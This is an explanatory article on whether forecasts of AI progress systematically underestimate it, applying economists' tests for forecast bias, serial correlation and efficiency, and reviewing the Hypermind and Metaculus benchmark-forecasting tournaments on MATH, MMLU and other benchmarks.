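# Whether forecasts of AI progress repeatedly underestimate it

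## Forecast errors and what it means for them to repeat

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do or how much money they will earn by a given date, or when they will first have a given ability. AI researchers, company leaders, experienced forecasters and members of the public make them. Since the mid-2010s, surveys and tournaments have recorded many of these forecasts, so anyone can later compare them with what happened. Forecasters often predict the best AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems.

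In many of the comparisons, AI did more, or did it sooner, than the forecasters expected. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence looked back at two years of surprises over language models, the systems behind chatbots, and predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress.

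If such errors repeat, a reader who knows nothing about AI can improve a published forecast by raising it by the usual shortfall. But if the errors come from a few large surprises that each made many forecasts wrong at once, the same adjustment may well make the next forecast worse. The difference matters to governments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review aimed mainly at US policymakers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that officials are already making decisions with immature forecasting methods, and that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check those methods.

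### Error, bias, efficiency and calibration

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects a score of 40% and the best system reaches 55%, the error is +15 percentage points. For dates, the error is the forecast date minus the actual date, so a milestone expected in 2030 that arrives in 2027 gives an error of +3 years. A positive error always means that the forecaster underestimated progress.

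Forecast errors are biased if their average differs from zero. They are serially correlated if an above-average error in one round tends to be followed by another in the next. The calculation of serial correlation first subtracts the average error, because a biased forecaster misses mostly on one side even if the errors are unrelated to each other.

Forecast efficiency is a more demanding standard. A forecast is efficient if nothing people knew when they made it predicts its error. This includes past errors, but only if the outcomes were already known, so in many cases whether a forecast counts as efficient depends on when it was made.

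A forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. The same idea applies to dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* interprets a date given with 50% confidence as about equally likely to turn out too early or too late. A forecaster can have no bias and still be badly calibrated, for instance by giving ranges so narrow that most outcomes fall outside them on one side or the other.

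### Three claims that need not go together

Someone who says that forecasters keep underestimating AI may mean that the average error is positive, that one error predicts the next, or that forecasters ignored information they had. Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Imagine a group that writes down five forecasts in January, for benchmark scores that come out at the end of each month from February to June. Here are three invented sets of errors, in percentage points:

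| What is true of the errors | February to June | Average | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | +7, +4, +1, +4, +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Serial correlation only | +4, +3, 0, −3, −4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Ignored information only | +2, +2, −4, −2, +2 | 0 | 0 |

Each value in the last column is calculated by multiplying each error's distance from the average by the next error's distance, adding up the four products, and dividing the total by the sum of the squared distances. For the errors that drift from +4 to −4, this gives 24/50, or 0.48.

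In the case of bias only, suppose that a laboratory reveals an unexpected training method in early February and that it raises all five scores. A tally would then show five underestimates, but all of them would come from one surprise that the forecasters could not have known about in January. The size of one error also doesn't help predict the next, since the unusually large +7 and the unusually small +1 are both followed by an average +4.

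The drifting errors average zero, and each is similar to the one before it. Progress ran ahead of the forecasts in late winter and fell behind them by early summer. The group could not have used this pattern, because it made all five forecasts before it could observe any errors. If it had made each forecast after seeing the previous result, the same errors would suggest that it was ignoring its past mistakes. Real forecasts often overlap in this way. Someone who forecasts two years ahead every January makes the second forecast before learning how the first turned out.

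Suppose that before January developers had publicly announced new models for February, March and June, and none for April or May. The errors in the last row average zero and neighbouring errors are uncorrelated, but the errors follow the announced release dates. A forecaster who added 2 points to the forecasts for months with a release and subtracted 3 from the others would have cut the errors to 0, 0, −1, +1 and 0.

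Each problem also needs a different correction. Forecasters can correct a lasting bias by adding a constant to every forecast, serial correlation by carrying over part of the latest error, and ignored information by using it. In the bias-only example, adding 4 points to next year's forecasts helps only if surprises like February's happen again. In real data, five errors would be too few to show whether they will, and the regressions economists use to test this need far more rounds of forecasts.

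### Adaptive and rational expectations

Economists encountered the problem of repeated errors in the 1950s in their work on inflation. Phillip Cagan was studying hyperinflations but had no data on what people at the time expected prices to do, according to the university handout *Adaptive Expectation and its weaknesses*. He instead used a rule that adjusts each new forecast by a fixed fraction of the last error, now known as adaptive expectations. QuantEcon's online lecture *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations* credits the rule to both Cagan and Milton Friedman.

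If forecasters follow the rule for long enough, each forecast becomes a weighted average of past outcomes, with the most weight on recent ones. That is harmless while the quantity fluctuates around a fixed level. But if the quantity keeps rising, an average of its past values is always below its next value, and the handout shows that the same kind of error then repeats every period. Someone who corrects half of each miss, on a quantity that rises 10 points a round, eventually stays 20 points below it. In QuantEcon's simulation the error has the opposite sign, because inflation gradually slows and the public's expectations stay above it throughout the decline. Forecasters who adjusted their estimate of the pace of AI progress this way would underestimate it during an acceleration and overestimate it during a slowdown.

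Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, suggested that expectations are "informed predictions of future events" and on the whole match what the relevant economic theory would predict. Under this hypothesis, people can disagree and their expectations can be wrong, but their errors average zero and are unrelated to information available at the time.

Muth's argument depends on the chance to profit from better forecasts. If a theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could speculate on the difference or sell the forecasts, and the opportunity would disappear once firms' expectations caught up. Econlib's account of rational expectations applies the same reasoning to shares, where investors search past price movements for patterns they can use. A survey about AI offers little chance to profit this way, so there is less reason to presume that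 its forecasts are efficient before looking at the record.

Muth showed that a weighted average of past values, the kind of forecast the adaptive rule produces, can be the best one available when shocks are permanent. His example of such a shock was technological change departing from its trend. So it can be reasonable for forecasters to adapt gradually, provided they correct by the right fraction of each error.

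He also discussed a finding from business surveys that reported expectations usually understate the size of the changes that follow. Outcomes have foreseeable and unforeseeable parts. A good forecast includes only the foreseeable part, so outcomes vary more than good forecasts do. Anyone who selects the most dramatic jumps in AI and then checks the forecasts for them will therefore find underestimates, even if the forecasters did everything right. A fair test of bias has to include the questions on which little happened.

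### What people forecast, and who does it

Most forecasts with known outcomes concern benchmark scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the usual score as the number of right answers. Dividing that by the number of questions gives a percentage. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and a system that solves 400 of them scores 80%. A few benchmarks are scored differently. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts, so a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1.

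A forecasting question also needs terms that set how its answer is decided. The terms of one prediction market question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* by December 31, 2025, name AI Digest as the organisation whose figure decides the answer. They also exclude AI systems with unfair advantages over the humans in the comparison. Such details affect the measured error. After publishing *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI corrected one benchmark outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%.

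Date questions are harder to settle, because someone has to judge whether a milestone has arrived. Some are fairly concrete, such as when AI will write a passable high-school history essay. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most work, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has panel members forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If forecasters expect a milestone in 2040, their error can be known today only if the milestone has already arrived. A count of the milestones reached so far leans towards underestimates of progress for that reason alone, because those that will arrive late are still missing.

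Revenue questions are usually about annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a year. Revenue can double or triple within a year, so the ratio of outcome to forecast is often more informative than the difference in dollars. Surveys also cover less precisely defined effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites forecasts of benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (the extra ability that AI gives its users).

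The people who answer fall into several groups, which can have quite different records:

- **AI researchers** know the technology, but few of them have practice in giving probabilities.
- **Superforecasters** have proved accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and need not know much about AI.
- **Crowds** are volunteers on forecasting platforms or in open surveys. The AI Futures Project takes the median of their individual medians as the group's forecast, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating it.
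- **The public** serves mainly as a comparison group in panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's.
- **Company leaders** see unreleased systems, and also have products to sell. They tend to make their predictions in interviews and essays, often without terms precise enough to score.

People who volunteer for a survey can be an unusual group. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, half of the 421 participants expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

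### Percentages and log-odds

Errors in percentage points are easy to read but treacherous to average, because a point does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. When a benchmark is far too hard for a system, large improvements leave the score near 0%. When it is too easy, the score sticks near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

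score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the curve flattens towards both ends. Ho and colleagues treat capability as a single number for convenience, which they accept is a simplification.

The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, are ln(p/(1−p)). For the curve above, this equals α(C − D), so on a given benchmark equal steps in capability become equal steps in log-odds. Using log-odds helps to avoid a mistake Todd says he made in his early forecasts, when he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than to one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18), the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and the rise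 from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

Plain log-odds understate how extreme a score is when it is close to a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Guessing alone earns about 25% on questions with four options, and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Epoch AI says the error rate of SWE-bench Verified is probably 5 to 10%.

Changing the scale can turn an average overestimate into an underestimate, although it never does this to a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 90% on one benchmark and sees 95%, then expects 50% on another and sees 44%. The average error is −0.5 percentage points, a slight overestimate of progress. In log-odds, the errors are +0.75 and −0.24, so their average is an underestimate.

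## The tests economists use for predictable forecast errors

To test for predictable errors, economists use regressions to estimate how past forecast errors varied with something the forecasters already knew, such as an earlier error or a recent change in their own forecast. Each estimate is a coefficient with a standard error, which measures how much the coefficient would vary by chance from one sample to another. If the coefficient is more than about two standard errors from the value that efficient forecasts would produce, economists usually reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were efficient.

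Most of this work concerns inflation, growth and interest rates, because forecasters have answered the same questions about them every quarter for decades. There is no comparable record of AI forecasts.

### Average errors and serial correlation

The simplest regression tests for bias:

error = a + noise

Here the estimate of a is the average error, and unbiased forecasts give a = 0. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applies this test to professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. From 1981 to 2019 the average error was −0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and −0.70 points four quarters ahead. On average, the forecasts were too high, and the error grew the further ahead they looked. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress,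 did better on growth. Its average errors one to five years ahead ranged from +0.27 to −0.62 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) also found, across 22 series of forecasts, that the average forecast was close to unbiased for most quantities. Interest rates were the main exception, which they think is likely because rates fell for most of the period and forecasters adjusted only partly to the decline. So the clearest bias in these surveys was in a quantity with a long trend, and most measures of AI progress also have long trends.

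To test for serial correlation, economists add the latest error that forecasters could have seen:

error = a + b × last known error + noise

For Treasury bill forecasts, Farmer and colleagues estimated b at 0.30 one quarter ahead and 0.13 four quarters ahead. With b = 0.30, if one error is 1 point above average, the next is expected to be 0.3 points above average. For the CBO's growth forecasts, the estimates were smaller, from 0.22 down to 0.08, and could easily be due to chance.

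### Overlapping lead times

The word "known" matters in that regression, because forecasts that look several rounds ahead have serially correlated errors even if the forecasters do everything right. Suppose a quantity moves by an independent random amount each quarter, and every quarter someone forecasts its value four quarters ahead. Each error is the sum of the four moves between the forecast and its outcome. The January and April forecasts share three of those moves, so their errors have a correlation of 3/4. Errors two quarters apart have a correlation of 1/2, errors three quarters apart 1/4, and errors further apart none. In general, if forecasters look h rounds ahead, neighbouring errors have a correlation of (h − 1)/h. The forecaster could not have used this pattern, because each error becomes known only after the later forecasts that share its moves have been made.

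Farmer and colleagues avoid overlap by comparing each forecast error with the one from a full lead time earlier, so the two periods are consecutive. For example, they would compare the four-quarter error for 2010 with the four-quarter error for 2009.

Overlap also makes an average error look more certain than it is. The usual remedy is the Newey–West standard error, which adds the links between nearby errors to the calculation:

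variance of the average = (1/n) × [c₀ + 2(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ)]

Here n is the number of errors, c₀ is their variance, and cⱼ is the covariance between errors j rounds apart. The weights wⱼ = 1 − j/(m + 1) shrink as j grows, and the analyst chooses m, the largest gap between rounds to include.

A set of 40 quarterly errors from four-quarter forecasts might have an average of +2 points and a standard deviation of 4. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 4/√40, or 0.63, and the average would be more than three standard errors from zero. But if errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the variance of the average is nearly four times as large, and the 40 forecasts carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The standard error roughly doubles to 1.25, and +2 is no longer clear evidence of bias.

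Errors in forecasts made at the same time can also be correlated, since one surprise can affect them all. Bordalo and colleagues therefore cluster their standard errors by forecaster and by quarter, which allows for any correlation between errors from the same forecaster or the same quarter. Clustering and Newey–West both need many survey rounds to work well. With only five or six annual surveys, neither gives a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in an average error, however many people took part.

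### Outcomes against forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a regression of the outcome on the forecast:

outcome = a + b × forecast + noise

The test fits the regression outcome = a + b × forecast, and forecasts pass if a = 0 and b = 1 jointly. If b is above 1, the forecasts vary too little: relative to the average error, high forecasts are too low and low forecasts are too high. If b is below 1, the forecasts vary too much. The regression also gives a correction, because a + b × forecast would have fitted past outcomes better than the forecast itself.

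Mincer and Zarnowitz used the same coefficients to divide up the mean squared error:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + remainder

Adding a constant to every forecast removes the part that comes from the average error, and rescaling the forecasts removes the part that contains b. No straight-line correction can reduce the part that remains.

Mincer and Zarnowitz tried this on business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. Most sets of forecasts failed the joint test, largely because of bias, and the most common bias was to underestimate consumer spending and gross national product, which were both growing strongly. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion a year, while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. In hindsight, adding $8.8 billion to each forecast would have removed 76% of the group's mean squared error. But Mincer and Zarnowitz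 add that such a correction improves future forecasts only if the process behind the numbers and the forecasters' method both stay much the same.

The CBO's growth forecasts show that the slope can be far from 1 even when there is no clear bias. Farmer and colleagues estimated b at 0.94 one year ahead, 0.03 three years ahead and −0.42 four years ahead. A high forecast was therefore almost no help in predicting high growth three years ahead, and growth four years ahead tended to be lower when the CBO had predicted more of it.

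Smaller departures from 1 deserve less attention, because a slope somewhat below 1 is normal in short records of a persistent series. For Treasury bills, b fell from 0.97 one quarter ahead to 0.86 at four quarters, and the standard test rejects a slope of 1 at the longer lead times. But when Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters whose beliefs started out centred on the truth, the average slope in samples of the same length also fell, from 0.96 to 0.83.

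### Revisions

All of these tests need outcomes. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, showed how to test forecasts using only the changes that forecasters make to them. He compared successive revisions of a forecast for the same event:

revision = a + b × previous revision + noise

An efficient forecaster revises only in response to news, which nobody can predict from what was already known, so b should be zero. Suppose someone forecasts in March that a benchmark score will be 50% in December, then raises the forecast to 54% in June, 57% in September and 59% in November. If that person's forecasts usually keep rising after a first increase, the June revision was too small, and a reader could have predicted the direction of the next two.

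Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them the revisions were positively correlated. According to Nordhaus (1985), an earlier version of the paper, tracking revisions to forecasts of a single event can sometimes detect inefficiency more easily than comparing forecasts of different events. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, recommends pooling the revisions across events when there are only a few forecasts of each. Testing revisions suits AI milestones that are still in the future, and the same logic applies to revisions to the probability of a yes-or-no event.

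Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, combined revisions with outcomes. They were uneasy about the usual practice of looking for any variable that predicts errors, because a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one. They wanted a test whose predictor came from a theory of how forecasters behave. Their regression is

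error = a + b × revision + noise

where the revision is the latest change in the consensus, meaning the average forecast, for that outcome. A positive b means that the consensus underreacts: after it rises, the outcome still tends to be higher. A negative b means that it overreacts.

The size of b has a concrete interpretation. Suppose that each quarter a fraction G of forecasters take in all the latest information and switch to the best available forecast, E. The others keep their old forecasts. The new consensus F is then

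F = G × E + (1 − G) × F(previous)

which rearranges to

E − F = ((1 − G)/G) × (F − F(previous))

The outcome differs from E only by an unforeseeable amount, so the consensus error equals (1 − G)/G times the revision, plus noise. So b = (1 − G)/G, which gives G = 1/(1 + b). The same equation holds if everyone updates every quarter but sees only a noisy signal of what is happening. G is then the weight they put on the new information.

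For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which implies a weight on new information of 1/2.23, or about 0.45. If the best forecast of inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the consensus forecast rises only to about 2.45%. If forecasters update only occasionally, the estimate implies that they do so every six to seven months on average. Bordalo and colleagues give the coefficient in the version of this study published in 2015 as 1.2, which implies nearly the same weight. In *What can survey forecasts tell us about informational rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko also followed forecasts after identifiable economic shocks and found that the average error took between six months and a year to halve.

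Forecasters could also know the best forecast but revise only part of the way toward it, because they dislike changing their story in front of clients. The regression result would be the same. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation explains much, because they found similar delays among consumers and in inflation expectations drawn from financial markets, and in neither case are there clients to impress.

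The delay varies over time. In their estimates, it shrank during the turbulent 1970s, was shortest around 1983 and 1984, and lengthened again as the economy calmed. It nearly disappeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which every forecaster noticed. Roman Frydman and a co-author tested whether the coefficients for US inflation forecasts stayed the same between 1970 and 2021. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, the co-author concludes that forecasters do not repeat the same errors. An adjustment estimated on one decade may therefore be wrong for the next.

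### The signature of adaptive expectations

Adaptive expectations leave a recognisable pattern in these tests. Let x be the outcome, F the forecast and e = x − F the error. The forecaster moves the next forecast by a fraction L of the error, while the outcome rises by g each round:

F(next) = F + L × e

x(next) = x + g

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

e(next) = (1 − L) × e + g

The error stops changing when e(next) equals e, which happens at e = g/L. With a rise of 10 points a round and L = 0.5, this gives the 20-point lag mentioned earlier. A first error of 10 grows to 15, 17.5 and then 18.75, approaching 20. A more cautious forecaster with L = 0.25 would end up 40 points behind.

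Real quantities rise unevenly, and the effect on serial correlation depends on whether the surprises last. If an unexpectedly large rise permanently raises the level, consecutive errors have a correlation of 1 − L, or 0.5 here. If the surprise is temporary, like a lucky score that the next system does not repeat, the correlation is −L/2, or −0.25, because the forecaster adjusts to each surprise after it has gone. In both cases the forecasts are 20 points too low on average, so someone who looks only for positive serial correlation could miss the underestimation when surprises are temporary.

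The regression of errors on revisions also detects this rule. An adaptive forecaster expects the level to stay flat, so an error of e changes the forecast for every future round by L × e. In the example, revisions of 5, 7.5 and 8.75 come before errors of 15, 17.5 and 18.75, so each error is the preceding revision plus 10. In general, the slope is (1 − L)/L, which implies a weight of L on new information, and the constant is g. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model the constant is zero, because informed forecasters already know about the trend. The constant therefore helps distinguish people who are slow to hear the news from people who ignore growth.

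Coibion and Gorodnichenko gave other evidence against adaptive expectations among inflation forecasters. If forecasters looked only at past inflation, other economic data should predict their errors. Interest rates and oil prices did predict the errors in regressions that left out forecast revisions, but not once revisions were included. Unemployment still predicted them, though Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest this could be a statistical accident.

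A forecaster can remove the lag by learning the slope as well. Suppose she adds an estimated pace to the latest outcome, and after each error corrects the pace by the fraction L. Her error is the actual rise minus her estimate of it, so

e(next) = (1 − L) × e + change in the rise

When the outcome rises by the same amount every round, the last term is zero and the errors shrink toward zero. In the invented example below, both forecasters use L = 0.5 and start with an error of 10. The outcome rises by 10 points a round at first, then by 15, and finally by 5.

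| Round | Rise in the outcome | Error of a forecaster who adapts the level | Error of a forecaster who adapts the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 2 | 10 | +15.0 | +5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | +18.8 | +1.3 |
| 5 | 15 | +24.4 | +5.6 |
| 6 | 15 | +27.2 | +2.8 |
| 7 | 5 | +18.6 | −8.6 |
| 8 | 5 | +14.3 | −4.3 |

Once the second forecaster has learned the pace, she errs only when it changes. If the pace kept increasing by 2 points every round, her forecasts would settle at 2/0.5, or 4, points too low. A group that underestimates AI progress in both fast and slow periods is probably neglecting growth. If its errors switch sign when progress slows, it is more likely to be adjusting its estimate of the pace too gradually. A record that covers only an acceleration is not enough to tell which mistake the group is making.

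### Individuals and the consensus

Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters often overreact to news even when their consensus underreacts. They ran the error-on-revision regression on both consensus and individual forecasts, using two surveys with around 40 forecasters each. The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, which indicates underreaction, while the individual coefficient was negative in 14, which indicates overreaction. For growth in nominal GDP, for example, the consensus coefficient was 0.56 and the individual one −0.22.

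The consensus can underreact while individual forecasters overreact, because people react to their own information and not to what others have seen. In a simple example, each of a series of separate events brings news that should move a forecast by 10 points, up or down with equal chance. Half of the forecasters see the news and move by 12, and the other half miss it and don't revise. The consensus moves by 6, which is 4 short of the full 10, so its coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67. The individuals who moved by 12 overshot by 2, which gives −2/12, or −0.17. Those who didn't revise have errors of +10 as often as −10, so they leave the individual coefficient unchanged.

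In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Their estimates imply that individuals typically react about 50% more strongly than they should, although individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Careless reporting could produce a negative coefficient even without overreaction, because accidentally entering too high a forecast raises the revision and lowers the error. To rule this out, Bordalo and colleagues related errors at one lead time to revisions at another, and still found overreaction.

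Economists have not settled how individual forecasters respond to new information. Fuhrer examined individual answers from US and European professional forecasters and from American consumers, and found that people underreact as individuals too. He argues that their forecasts stay close to a long-run average or another salient number. Economists can test for this anchoring with a regression on the distance between the forecast and that number.

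If the median forecast of a panel of AI forecasters lags only because members know different things, someone who combines their forecasts could reasonably move the result further in the direction of its latest revision. But telling each member to react more strongly to new information could make their individual forecasts worse.

### Large and small revisions

A single coefficient can also hide differences in how forecasters respond to big and small news. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, examined 63,601 forecasts of company sales growth, each an average across analysts. After small and moderate revisions, errors tended to go in the same direction as the revision, which means analysts had underreacted. After extreme revisions, errors tended to go in the opposite direction, which means they had overreacted. Serial correlation in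 the errors followed the same pattern, positive for ordinary errors and negative for very large ones.

Their explanation is that sales growth combines a lasting part, which changes moderately, with a temporary part, which occasionally jumps a long way. An extreme result is usually temporary, so analysts should give it less weight in their forecasts. If they instead respond to all news in the same proportion, even the best single proportion makes them overreact to extreme news and underreact to ordinary news.

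This gives some reason not to add the usual upward correction to AI forecasts right after a spectacular result. But the argument depends on big jumps being temporary, and the best score on a fixed benchmark does not fall back after a jump, although the next rise may be smaller. The forecasts after September 11 also suggest that people can respond about correctly to a large, visible shock.

### Forecasters who do not know the trend

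Economists long interpreted failures on these tests as a sign that forecasters were irrational. Farmer and colleagues object that the tests also assume forecasters know the process that generates the data, including how quickly shocks fade and what the long-run level is. Their simulated forecasters are rational, updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise probabilities, but they have to learn the process as they go.

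For interest rates, the process has two parts that forecasters cannot observe separately:

rate = μ + x

μ(next) = μ + permanent shock

x(next) = ρ × x + temporary shock

The long-run level μ changes over time, and the deviation from it, x, fades at a speed set by ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. The forecast h quarters ahead is μ + ρʰ × x. Forecasters don't know γ, the share of the variance in new shocks that is permanent. If they believe γ is small, they expect rates to recover after a fall.

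Farmer and colleagues start their simulated forecasters in 1951 with a mean belief of 0.76 for ρ and 0.09 for γ, so the forecasters expect most interest rate movements to be over within a couple of years. This was reasonable given the history, since yields on long-term British government bonds had never risen above 6% between 1727 and 1951. Interest rates then rose for three decades and fell for almost four, but the simulated forecasters, like the real ones, kept expecting a return to normal. For instance, when the Federal Reserve cut rates from 1985 to 1987, both groups repeatedly predicted a rise, and their forecasts were too high each time.

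For growth, the simulated forecasters don't know how much of a recession's damage is permanent. After the 2008–09 recession the CBO predicted unusually fast growth that did not arrive, and in the late 1990s it kept predicting less growth than occurred. The model reproduces both episodes. Its coefficients are often close to the real ones:

| Test | Treasury bills, 3 quarters ahead: survey | Same: model | GDP growth, 4 years ahead: CBO | Same: model |
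|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, percentage points | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.62 | −0.85 |
| Error on last known error | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Outcome on forecast | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Error on revision | 0.62 | 0.89 | −1.63 | −0.78 |

The model fits growth less well at other lead times. Two years ahead, its average error is −1.65 points, compared with −0.27 for the CBO.

Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the forecasters' errors, and only then asked whether a sensible person could have held those beliefs in 1951. They show that rational people could have made these errors, but not that the actual forecasters were rational.

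Their simulations, in which the truth is known, give more convincing evidence of how long such errors can last. They generated 500 artificial histories of 275 quarters each. When forecasters started with beliefs centred on the truth, serial correlation and the error-on-revision coefficient both averaged about zero. When forecasters initially believed that movements fade faster than they really do, serial correlation averaged between 0.16 and 0.19, and the error-on-revision coefficient between 0.18 and 0.41. After almost 70 years, these forecasters' beliefs were still well short of the truth. Forecasters can learn little about the long run from quarterly fluctuations, and when they notice that movements last longer than expected, they cannot easily tell whether ρ or γ is the cause.

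The sign of the errors depends on forecasters' starting beliefs. In a third set of simulations, forecasters expected movements to last longer than they did, and serial correlation averaged −0.34 one quarter ahead. People could therefore rationally underestimate AI progress for years if they began with the view that surges soon fade and the surges lasted, or overestimate it for just as long if they began by expecting permanent acceleration. Farmer and colleagues expect people to learn much faster about quantities that repeat a regular cycle or fluctuate without long swings.

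The simulated forecasters cannot use their past errors to do better, because their forecasts already take those errors into account correctly. At every date they expect their next error to be zero on average. An economist who runs the regression decades later finds a pattern because she has data from the whole period.

Attempts to use these patterns to improve forecasts have had mixed results. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite Crowe's calculation that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have cut the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Farmer and colleagues cite work by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in which past revisions predicted errors over the full sample, but adding them to a forecasting model made its forecasts of new data worse.

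## Tournaments and crowd platforms with resolved AI questions

Forecasting tournaments are the closest equivalent in AI to the surveys that economists test for bias. The organisers set the questions, the deadline for forecasts and the rules for settling each question before anyone knows the answers. Participants give probabilities, which the organisers later score, often paying the most accurate participants. Critics can then check every forecast, including unremarkable ones they would otherwise forget. But the organisers choose the questions, and in the AI tournaments so far, that choice has strongly affected whether forecasts look biased.

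### Hypermind's first round

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. CIFAR-10 robust accuracy measures how often a system correctly classifies images that have been slightly altered to fool it.

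| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error, points | Error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The results for MATH and MMLU each fell outside the 90% interval, the range that the forecasters as a group thought 90% likely to contain the result. The other two results fell inside theirs, but well away from the middle. The average error was +11.6 points, but only +3.0 without MATH.

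The MATH error also depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics, on June 30, 2022, the date the question asked about, and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high. But the same forecasters also underestimated the record for June 2023, expecting 21% when it was 69.6%. They expected 52% by June 2025, which Minerva nearly reached three years early.

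Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried very hard. The prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record that worked without that limit. Its forecast of MATH scores for 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile.

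The forecasters overestimated progress on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that a safety property was improving more slowly than expected while other abilities were improving faster. The error is weak evidence for that, since it was under 4 points and the result fell inside the forecast interval. Still, it suggests that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on everything related to AI.

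Nobody had recorded comparable forecasts from machine-learning researchers, but Steinhardt suspected they would have done even worse. In 2021 he had been surprised by how quickly Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do.

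### Whether the second round corrected for the first

In July 2022 Steinhardt published the first-round errors and then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) also gives the median forecasts at the time on Hypermind and on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast for points and reputation.

| Forecaster | MATH, median | Error | MMLU, median | Error |
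|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Metaculus | 74% | −4.4 | about 83% | about +3 |
| Steinhardt | about 73% | about −3 | about 83% | about +3 |
| *Result, June 2023* | *69.6%* | | *86.4%* | |

Hypermind's forecasters largely corrected for their miss on MATH, but not for the one on MMLU. They had raised their MATH forecast for 2023 from 21% to 64.1%, and the result was well within their range. Their error, measured in log-odds, shrank from 1.94 to 0.25. Their MMLU error doubled from 0.44 to 0.88, and the result was again far outside their range.

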